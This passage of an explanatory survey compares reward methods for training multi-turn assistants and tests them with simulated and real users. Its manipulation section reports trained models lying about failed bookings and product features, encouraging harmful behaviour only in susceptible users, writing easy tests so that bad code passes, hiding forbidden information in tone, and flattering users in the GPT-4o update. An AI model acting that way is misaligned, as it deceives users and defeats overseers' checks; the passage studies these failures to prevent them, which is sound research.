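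The program standardizes the rewards among questions at the same point in a conversation to get an advantage, *A*, and trains the policy to imitate each question with a weight of exp(*A*/β). If β is 1, a question whose reward is one standard deviation above average has a weight of 2.7, and one whose reward is a standard deviation below has a weight of 0.37. Every weight is positive, so the policy learns to imitate all of GLM-5.1's questions to some degree, and in this respect the method is closer to SFT than to GRPO. Zhang and colleagues stress that the policy isn't simply copying GLM-5.1, and it does learn to imitate some questions much more than others.

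SFT on the best paths through the graph produced most of the improvement. It raised coverage from 0.49 to 0.60 when the task was missing and from 0.38 to 0.63 when most details were missing too. DialogGRPO added another 0.04 in each case. Removing *Q* from the reward lowered coverage to 0.58 and 0.60. The policy still learned about as many facts per question, but they were less useful for the final answer.

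#### The comparison with CollabLLM

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, the model that CollabLLM uses, and tested both.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Asks, task missing | Coverage | Asks, most details missing too | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.8% | 0.50 | 1.2% | 0.35 |
| CollabLLM | 3.2% | 0.59 | 4.4% | 0.37 |
| DialogGRPO | 76.6% | 0.61 | 82.0% | 0.49 |

The comparison strongly favors DialogGRPO, which trained on other requests from the same benchmark, while CollabLLM trained on documents, code and mathematics. The rules also affect the result, because VagueBench counts a draft followed by a question as an answer and ends the conversation there, although offering a draft and then asking a question can be a sensible way to work on a document.

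Even so, the table is evidence that the habit of asking doesn't transfer well from CollabLLM's three tasks to everyday requests. It also shows that asking isn't always what improves the answer. When only the task was missing, CollabLLM's coverage was almost as good as DialogGRPO's, though it hardly asked anything. The benefit of asking is clear only when most of the details are missing.

The simulated user in VagueBench answers every relevant question and never loses patience, so Zhang and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. The graph has the same limitation because the facts at each point only accumulate, so it can't represent a user who changes their mind.

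### Choosing a method

These methods differ greatly in how much text they generate. The table shows how many assistant responses each method must generate to give credit to 20 responses, four at each turn, assuming every conversation has exactly five turns. It doesn't count any conversation histories collected beforehand.

| Method | Responses generated | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation reward | 20 | Nothing further |
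| FACA | 20 | A label for each user reaction |
| MICA | 20 | A judge's rating after every turn |
| NeMo, horizon of 2 | 36 | A simulated user whose state can be restored |
| REFUEL or RTPO | 60 | Restarts from any turn; for RTPO, updates in reverse order |
| CollabLLM, *w* = 2, three continuations | 104 | A grade for each continuation |
| DialogGRPO | None during training | A graph for each request and a list of the missing facts |

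The gap between the first and sixth rows grows with the number of continuations, and the gap between the first and fifth rows grows with the length of the conversation. In a 20-turn conversation, running every alternative to the end takes more than ten times as many responses as whole-conversation training.

A fixed dataset of ranked responses is the best choice for a first attempt on a small budget. The developer needs the simulator only once, can read the data before training, and can reuse the data for another model. SFT is worth testing carefully before anything more expensive, since it accounted for most of the gain in both NeMo and DialogGRPO.

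If that isn't enough, the next step depends on what the developer can measure. When conversations are short and a program can check the final result, whole-conversation GRPO is a good choice because few methods are as simple, and adding the user's reactions takes almost no extra work. When each turn visibly changes the user's state, as in emotional support or perhaps tutoring, MICA's ratings give more information for the same number of conversations. DialogGRPO suits requests such as intake forms and bookings, where the developer can list the missing facts in advance.

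Sampled continuations are most suitable for open-ended work such as writing, where nothing reliably measures progress after each turn and a good question improves the result within two or three turns. Even there, NeMo's single continuation per response is worth trying before CollabLLM's three. GRPO compares several responses at once and averages over many histories, so it may be better to use the same computation for more histories than for more continuations of each response. A developer can test this with two short training runs that generate the same number of responses. A third run with a whole-conversation reward would show whether looking ahead from each turn helps enough to justify the extra work.

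## Whether looking ahead teaches a model to manipulate users

When a reward depends on the user's later messages, a model can earn it by helping the user. It can also earn it by flattering them, pressing them for a decision or persuading them to expect less, all of which can change what they say.

Suppose a user wants a tokenizer function that keeps capital letters. The reward is 1 if the user ends the conversation satisfied and 0 otherwise, minus the penalty CollabLLM uses for code, 0.0005 per token. In one conversation, the assistant asks about capitals and writes a function that keeps them, and the user says thanks. In another, it writes a function that converts everything to lower case. When the user objects, the assistant replies that professionals always do this and only beginners keep capitals. The user believes this false claim and says thanks. If each conversation has 900 tokens,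 each earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If the reward instead depended on whether the code passed tests of the original request, the honest conversation would still earn 0.55, but the misleading one would earn −0.45.

Changing a user's mind isn't wrong in itself. If the function is for a search index, lower case may be better, and a good assistant would mention it. Some training rewards influence directly. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards each turn by the change in a simulated listener's beliefs, measured from the output probabilities of the model playing the listener. The trained model persuaded better than models rewarded only for the final outcome. However, when Chen and colleagues tested mainstream models on marketing conversations with their simulated customer, higher response quality did not reliably come with greater persuasiveness.

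### Judging advice by its consequences

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that single-session ratings favor agreement and reassurance, even when a less comfortable answer would serve the user better later. This weakness of ordinary feedback motivates looking ahead, and in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy by letting evaluators see the consequences of advice before rating it.

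They trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees a table of three products with their prices and eight features each. The customer can't see the features but has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer, who talks to the chatbot, buys one product or none, and compares the service with that of another chatbot. In the standard version, the customer makes this comparison right after deciding what to buy. In RLHS, the customer first sees a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

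The team also calculated how much the customer actually gained. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option was $800 scores 0.8.

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. During training on hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that no option met the requirement.

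Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots, half with each version. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement and could keep or return it. The researchers used these decisions to calculate the regret rate.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
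| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains on user ratings, because people rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one until they learned the outcome. The difference in utility is more than five times its standard error. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, so the size of the effect in other conversations is less certain. People who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so that rating couldn't reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product.

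The honesty also carried over to other tasks. After training on shopping alone, the hindsight version of Llama-3-8B averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests and the immediate-feedback version averaged 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the original model. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, changed much less.

Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing two estimates of the user's utility, *U*:

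foresight value = E[*U*], using what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = E[*U*], using a separate model of the world

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving the user false hopes, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. Even if the world model makes mistakes, lying doesn't raise the hindsight value, because the chatbot's words don't affect those mistakes.

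A multiturn-aware reward meets this condition only in part. The user simulator reads the conversation in order to continue it, so misleading words can change the continuation. Only the check against a fixed goal serves as the separate world model. RLHS is therefore good evidence for grading with facts the user lacked, but weaker evidence for adding more turns. If the simulated customer had kept chatting without seeing the television, the rating would probably have stayed high.

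### When the user's approval is the reward

Two months before RLHS, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model only for user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users, using KTO, a method that doesn't need paired responses.

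In one task, the assistant tries to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The team then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the assistant began to earn reward by discouraging users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

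In another task, users described a temptation such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging it, and the background text in their prompts implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. When the team made every user reward encouragement, adding safety examples didn't help much, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data.

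These users were simulated, and the team had designed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that training can find such users if they exist, but not how common they are. It is also weak evidence about the effect of looking ahead, since the conversations about temptations contained only one response and the booking conversations only two. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm, though they suspect unstable training was the reason.

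Their action-advice task comes closest to a multiturn-aware reward. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acts on the advice and returns to the conversation. The simulation makes the harmful choice feel good at first, which raises the user's later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because the training counted the pleasant consequence but not the harmful ones. The team calls this setup unrealistic, but a real reward that looks only two turns ahead could easily miss later harm in the same way.

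Later work studies people instead of simulated users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or behavior. Developers need both measurements because a model can persuade people without manipulating them, or try to manipulate them and fail.

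### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

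The tests before release did not prevent it. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the model.

OpenAI describes training in which the model writes responses to a prompt and reward signals rate each response, so this was not a multiturn-aware reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions change over time. Collecting the same thumbs-up three turns later would not necessarily have helped, because a user who enjoys flattery now may still enjoy it then.

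### Engagement as a training target

The most detailed account of training for engagement is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta measured breadth (roughly how regularly people used the product) and depth (how much its users engaged with it). In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

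The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' rankings of how engaging responses were. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They considered these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help select training examples. One reason was that users often skip the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor scores long answers higher than questions. Another was that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor gives flattery higher scores.

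Looking ahead would affect these two biases differently. If the program simulates the conversation up to the final answer, the early question gets credit for the later thumbs-up, which removes the bias against asking. But flattery at the end still gets a thumbs-up, and now the earlier responses that led to it get credit too.

A stand-in for engagement can also fail, as version 12 shows. The reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but in a test with real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The user test caught this failure, but it would not reveal whether engagement had risen at users' expense, because it measures only how much people use the product.

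Chat logs suggest that a reward for continued conversation might reinforce a chatbot's expressions of romantic interest and claims of sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was over 50% longer.

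These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have both talked longer and prompted the model to claim sentience. A predictor trained on logs would reward such claims either way, because it learns to reward whatever tends to precede long conversations. A multiturn-aware reward computed from sampled continuations would reward a claim of sentience only if it made the simulated user stay longer. That reward is safer in this respect, but if the claim does keep people talking, it will reinforce the claim more precisely.

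Recommender systems already optimize for longer-term behavior. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards at Pinterest for deeper sessions and for interest in new topics, with penalties for signs of a bad experience. These rewards increased engagement and retention in tests with users, and Pinterest has deployed them. So systems can optimize for long-term engagement at scale, at least when choosing what to show. But neither company trained a chatbot with a multiturn-aware reward for engagement, so we can't tell from their results whether such a chatbot would manipulate people.

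### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection to rewarding a model for later results, which is that an early step can make a later evaluation easier to pass. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes test cases for a programming task, then writes code that has to pass them. The test cases earn points for being correct, but not for covering difficult inputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the test-writing step with the later reward for the code. Trained this way, the model learned to write tests so easy that bad code passed. It earned a high reward, but its code scored poorly on a separate set of thorough tests.

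MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on its own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens next. The overseer can be a person or a model. In the programming experiment, the result of the code no longer affected how the model learned to write tests, so the model gained nothing by writing easy ones. It earned less measured reward than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its code did better on the thorough tests.

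If the assistant asks about the tokenizer, a MONA overseer reads the questions and estimates whether the answers will help. CollabLLM instead computes its multiturn-aware reward by simulating the answers and grading the result, so a response can earn credit for an effect that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval MONA relies on, roughly from safest to least safe. The fifth is to let the AI finish the task in a simulator, which is essentially what CollabLLM does. They write that this method gives up most of MONA's benefits.

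They also tested approval based on simulated outcomes. A model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. When a frozen model made the decision and the approval depended on how that decision scored, the rewriting model learned to convey nationality through a more positive or negative tone. When the approval came from a model that only checked the text for nationality, the decisions did not depend on nationality. CollabLLM's pre-generated dataset resembles the frozen-model version, since a model other than the one in training writes the continuations.

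A model trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy unless the overseer recognizes its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. An assistant might fail to learn more ordinary strategies. Wu and colleagues' helpfulness judge preferred the guessed function to the clarifying questions, so a model with that judge as its overseer would learn to guess.

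In a small grid-world experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's estimates. The agent then had to optimize over more steps to do well, but this also made cheating more likely. The researchers designed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. MONA also can't prevent flattery within a single response, which they regard as a separate problem.

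RLHS replaces predictions with outcomes and MONA does the reverse, but they disagree less than they seem to. Outcomes are a good basis for a reward when the model can't alter the standard that defines success. In the shopping task, the chatbot can't change the table that determines whether a television has 8K resolution, but in the programming task, the model writes the tests that determine whether its code passes. The standard also must not reward a method the developer has forbidden, which happened in the loan task even though the standard was fixed.

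### Which design choices matter

The training setups above differ in several ways, so it is easy to blame looking ahead for a problem that has another cause.

| Setup | Who or what grades | Goal fixed in advance | How far the reward looks | Engagement rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | No, only approval counts | One or two turns in the main tests | No |
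| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including user ratings | Not for user ratings | One response | Not stated |
| Nie and colleagues | Mainly a model of annotators' preferences | No | One response | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customer who knows the outcome | Yes | Past the purchase | No |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Overseer | Depends on the task | One step, plus a forecast | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Tests or a reference answer, and an LLM judge | Yes | Two further turns | Yes |

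The clearest examples of flattery and deception come from setups in which the reward depends partly on approval and covers only the next one or two turns. A short window therefore doesn't prevent either behavior. Who does the grading and whether the goal is fixed seem to matter more than the length of the window.

CollabLLM is fairly well protected against rewarding manipulation because it fixes the goal before the conversation and gives no points for the user's approval. But influencing the user can still raise the reward. Suppose the assistant's code has failed, and another attempt would take 600 tokens and succeed 13% of the time, which is about the trained model's overall pass rate. On average, trying again adds 0.13 to the reward for success and subtracts 0.30 for length. Persuading the user to accept the faulty code and leave therefore scores 0.17 higher than trying to fix it, if the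 persuasion is short. Trying to fix it scores higher if success has a weight above 0.30 / 0.13, or about 2.3.

The engagement score could also reward manipulation. The judge reads the user's messages, so it may grade the assistant higher when the user is enthusiastic, whether or not the enthusiasm is deserved. In their impact statement, Wu and colleagues discuss human oversight and participants' privacy, but not manipulation. A developer can test for the effect by having the judge grade the same conversations with and without the user's reactions. If the grades differ much, leaving the reactions out is safer.

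A longer window helps if the user discovers the problem before it ends. In the opening example, a user who runs the function two turns later will notice the missing capitals and withdraw the thanks. This works only if the simulated user checks the result and doesn't give in too easily. *UserLM-R1* (2026) tests how easily simulated users give in, using 220 cases in which an agent tries to make the user abandon a goal through tactics such as false urgency. If the harm appears only after the window ends, extra turns only give the model more chances to influence the user, so it makes sense to fix the goal before lengthening the window.

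For harm that takes months to develop, *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking changes in users, such as a loss of skills, and using these measurements as constraints or as feedback in training. Constraints seem safer because, unlike a reward, they give the model no incentive to improve a measurement beyond the required level.

Average scores can hide targeted manipulation, as they did in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If only 2% of users are susceptible, most randomly chosen conversations will also look fine. A more efficient check is to send the model the same request with two user descriptions, one suggesting a dependent person and the other an independent one, and compare the advice. Some differences are appropriate, such as simpler explanations, but the assistant should not encourage one user to do something it warns the other against.

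## Testing the trained model on new tasks and with people

A model can learn to raise its reward without becoming more useful, so a developer also needs tests that don't depend on the reward. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with simulated users on its three training tasks, then on questions about short stories, and finally with 201 people.

### Results with simulated users

Every version of CollabLLM starts from Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues compared the trained versions with two baselines, the untrained model and the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions, suggest next steps and be concise. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, as it had in training.

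| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% passing) | Mathematics (% correct) | Average gain over the prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | – |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | – |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 5% |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 14% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 13% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 18.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is for online DPO and averages relative gains of 5.1% for documents, 18.2% for code and 32.0% for mathematics. The scores themselves rose by 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The relative gains look large because the starting scores are low. In mathematics, a 32% gain means 33 correct answers out of 200 instead of 25.

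Eight extra problems could easily be luck. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.5 points in mathematics and, with 600 problems, 1.9 points in code. Each gain is about one standard error, though the true standard error is probably smaller because both models attempted the same problems. The stronger evidence is that all four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, although they learned from related data, so their results aren't fully independent. It's unclear from the table which training method is best, since PPO did best on documents and code but barely beat the prompt in mathematics.

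The other two measures, the assistant's tokens per conversation and the interactivity score, changed more. The table gives both, with interactivity here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Documents | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2,490 tokens, 46 | 1,590 tokens, 22 | 3,400 tokens, 44 |
| Prompted | 2,180 tokens, 62 | 1,510 tokens, 34 | 2,900 tokens, 46 |
| SFT | 2,210 tokens, 68 | 1,350 tokens, 42 | 2,880 tokens, 58 |
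| PPO | 2,000 tokens, 78 | 1,350 tokens, 41 | 2,590 tokens, 52 |
| Offline DPO | 2,150 tokens, 82 | 1,350 tokens, 47 | 2,400 tokens, 50 |
| Online DPO | 2,000 tokens, 92 | 1,310 tokens, 52 | 2,370 tokens, 60 |

The assistant trained with online DPO wrote 13.3% less on average than the prompted model. The reported 46.3% gain in interactivity is slightly too high, because for mathematics the paper compares the trained model's score of 60 with the untrained model's 44 instead of the prompted model's 46. Using 46 lowers the gain to 44.4%.

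### Transfer to ambiguous questions

Abg-CoQA is a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents, and the question is "Where did they go when they left?" The question could be about all three leaving the zoo or about the grandparents leaving the child. A model should ask what an ambiguous question means and answer a clear one directly. Wu and colleagues used Abg-CoQA to test the version they had trained only on coding, with online DPO.

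| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on ambiguous questions more than three times as often as the untrained model, but it also did so on about 28% of clear questions, compared with 10% for the untrained model. The average in the last column gives both kinds of question equal weight. In use, CollabLLM makes more correct decisions about whether to ask than the untrained model only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. If one in ten is ambiguous, it asks for clarification on 302 of every 1,000 questions, and only 53 of those are ambiguous.

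This could mean that training only made the model readier to ask. A measure from signal detection theory separates readiness from the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart:

*d*′ = z(share asked when ambiguous) − z(share asked when clear)

The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that asks at random has a *d*′ of 0. From the table, *d*′ is 0.32 for the untrained model, 0.66 for CollabLLM and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Training on code therefore roughly doubled the model's ability to recognize ambiguity in stories, which is good evidence of transfer. GPT-4o recognizes ambiguity about as well as CollabLLM but seldom asks.

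Kim and colleagues tested whether the model's clarifying questions were good and led to correct answers, which the previous test doesn't measure. They used 800 factual questions, half of them ambiguous, and a simulated user who answered any clarifying question. CollabLLM's responses contained a correct answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Llama without the CollabLLM training, a difference well within the margin of error.

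Kim and colleagues also tried five new kinds of task with simulated users who hadn't yet worked out what they wanted. CollabLLM helped these users discover more of what they wanted than untrained Llama did when the task was data visualization code or a research abstract. It did worse for travel plans, image prompts and website components, and slightly worse overall. Its training evidently helps with some new tasks and not others, so a developer has to test the model on the kind of request it will receive.

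### What newer models change

Llama-3.1-8B is a weak model by current standards, which affects the results differently from task to task. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people talked to nine models. In mathematics tutoring, the person gave the right answer at the end of 50% of conversations with Llama-3.1-8B and 78% of those with GPT-4o. With simulated students, the figures were 46% for Llama and 90% for GPT-5. A stronger model has less room to improve and can more often correct a wrong guess, so asking questions first may help it less.

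Newer models also differ greatly in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) let three models question the user during underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, while every other model asked at most 5% of the time.

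Many of these questions were useless. Together, the models asked 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, and only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant.

On the business requests in *FDE-Bench* (2026), agents asked at least one question in 80 to 100% of runs without being told to. Requiring them to ask before starting work multiplied the number of questions by 1.4 to 3.0, but the additional questions were less likely to uncover a relevant requirement. The comparison covers only five cases, but all eight systems showed the same pattern. A reward that mainly encourages more questions would help models like these little, and the test should measure whether the questions are useful.

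### CollabLLM's study with people

The 201 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants: untrained Llama, prompted Llama or CollabLLM. They first made notes on their topic, then had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the interaction from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and at the end they rated both the document and the interaction on the same scale.

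According to the abstract, CollabLLM "increases user satisfaction by 17.6%". Wu and colleagues don't explain the figure, but it matches the difference in the share of people who rated their document 9 or higher. It therefore appears to be a difference in percentage points and not a relative increase in the average rating. The published percentages fit groups of 61 people for the untrained model and 58 for CollabLLM, which gives these approximate margins of error:

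| Measure | Untrained | CollabLLM | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document rated 8 or higher | 88.5% | 91.4% | 2.9 | −8 to 14 |
| Document rated 9 or higher | 39.3% | 56.9% | 17.6 | 0 to 35 |
| Interaction highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% | 21.2 | 4 to 39 |

There is fairly good evidence that people found CollabLLM more engaging, but the evidence for better documents is borderline. The difference in document quality depends on the rating used as a cutoff, and it nearly disappears at 8. Participants also spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one.

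#### What the required length hides

Someone who was happy with the draft after three exchanges still had to find something to say in five more. This may be partly why ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, though the model may also have been worse at long conversations. Since nobody could stop early, whether because the first draft was good or because the questions were annoying, the time saved must come mostly from quicker exchanges, perhaps because there was less to read.

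The instructions also favored an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to answer at least six questions about their document before the conversation, so they had many answers ready. Wu and colleagues told them not to paste in all their notes at once and to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions. Outside a study, many people would paste in their notes, leaving the assistant much less to ask about. The rating scale's description of a good interaction also mentioned useful follow-up questions.

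#### Why writing is a weak test

The study included no coding or mathematics, so it did not test whether people produce more working programs or correct solutions with CollabLLM. Ratings of writing also don't distinguish models well. In Dou and colleagues' study, people rated writing with Llama-3.1-8B at 8.67 and with GPT-4o at 8.45, although GPT-4o was far better at tutoring.

Ratings also vary from person to person. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same model, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point 42% of the time. If each person rates only one assistant, as in Wu and colleagues' study, these differences add noise to the comparison between assistants.

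#### What participants complained about

One participant wrote that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. Participants liked CollabLLM for making them think of new things and for helping them focus on one part of a story at a time. But one said it had asked for information they had already given and didn't know about a recent sporting event.

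The first of these complaints about CollabLLM matters most for the reward, because the interactivity judge may give credit for repeated questions. To count them, a developer can have a separate model compare each question with the user's earlier messages, then check a sample by hand.

Kim and colleagues kept the eight-turn minimum in their study with 75 people but didn't include CollabLLM, so their study doesn't show whether these results hold up. Suh and colleagues found no benefit for people from training a model with a role-playing simulator, but they used a different reward.

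### A test procedure

It makes sense to run the automatic tests first and recruit people only for a model that passes them. The developer should compare the trained model against the untrained one, both with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions. A model trained the same way but with *w* = 0 is also a useful comparison, because it shows whether looking ahead made a difference. The developer should choose the main measure before seeing any results, since setting the threshold for a good document at 8 instead of 9 can change the conclusion.

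#### Complete and incomplete versions of the same task

A test needs some complete requests to detect needless questions. The best design pairs each complete request with an incomplete version and scores both in the same way. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) did this for data science. One original task is to build a model that predicts the number of bicycle rentals, recorded in a column called "count". In the ambiguous version, this column is renamed "val_1", a plausible but wrong column called "val_2" is added, and the instruction is to predict the "value". The original scoring program grades both versions.

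When they couldn't ask questions, the five agents predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the ambiguous tasks and never mentioned the ambiguity. Letting them ask one question recovered much of the lost performance. But prompts that encouraged questions also made agents ask needless questions on complete tasks, while more cautious prompts led them to guess silently. No combination of model and prompt avoided both problems.

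Complete requests also show how much of an improvement comes from asking. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with DialogGRPO and measured how well its answers covered what the user wanted:

| Request | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Task missing | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Most details missing too | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The trained model asked about only 5% of the complete requests, so asking can't explain the gain in the first row. The gain was no larger when the task was missing, so much of it may come from generally better answers. Only the last row suggests a clear benefit from asking, of about 0.13.

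#### An unseen simulator and different judges

Multi-turn tests should use a simulated user that played no part in training, preferably one fine-tuned on real conversations. Changing only the simulator's underlying model is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4-mini and then with Claude Haiku 4.5, and their trained model kept its lead both times. All three simulated users followed the same theory of how people discover what they want, so the test couldn't show whether that theory was right.

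The simulated user's answers need checking as well. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of them added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, so an assistant can lose points for asking a sensible question and acting on the answer.

A simulated user's satisfaction is also a poor measure of success. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback. The developer should instead measure success with tests of the finished code or a checklist of requirements. For qualities that only a judge can grade, the developer should use different models and a different rubric from those used in training.

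Even good automatic ratings may not rank writing assistants correctly. Dou and colleagues gave their simulated users detailed profiles of real people's preferences and habits. Across 27 combinations of assistant and document type, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the interaction was 0.70. For the nine assistants overall, it was only 0.37, probably because people rated most of them almost equally.

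#### A blind comparison by people

A test of a multiturn-aware reward should give each assistant its own conversation, because side-by-side choices at each turn, as in Suh and colleagues' study, compare only single responses. Each participant could do two similar tasks, one with each assistant, in random order and without knowing which assistant is which. Afterwards, they would choose the assistant they would rather use again.

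Participants should be free to stop at any time, and the developer should record the time taken, the number of turns and how many people gave up. Participants can also list their requirements before starting, so that other people who don't know which assistant helped can check the finished work against the list. At least some tasks should have a result that a program can check.

#### How many people to recruit

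Suppose that people would choose the trained model 58% of the time, about what Suh and colleagues found for their best assistant. The number of independent choices needed to tell this from 50% is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

Here *p* is the true win rate. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With *p* = 0.58, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.415)² / 0.0064, or about 300 choices. Detecting a win rate of 54% would require about 1,200.

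The formula assumes one choice per person. Several choices from the same conversation carry less information than the same number from different people, because someone who likes an assistant's style will probably keep choosing it. With *m* choices per conversation and a correlation of ρ between them, the total number of choices required grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

| Choices per conversation | Correlation | Choices needed | Conversations needed |
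|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 305 | 305 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 427 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 671 | 135 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,525 | 305 |

Asking each person for five choices reduces the number of people needed, unless each person makes the same choice every time. The analysis also has to allow for the correlation between these choices. To do this, Suh and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole conversations instead of single choices.

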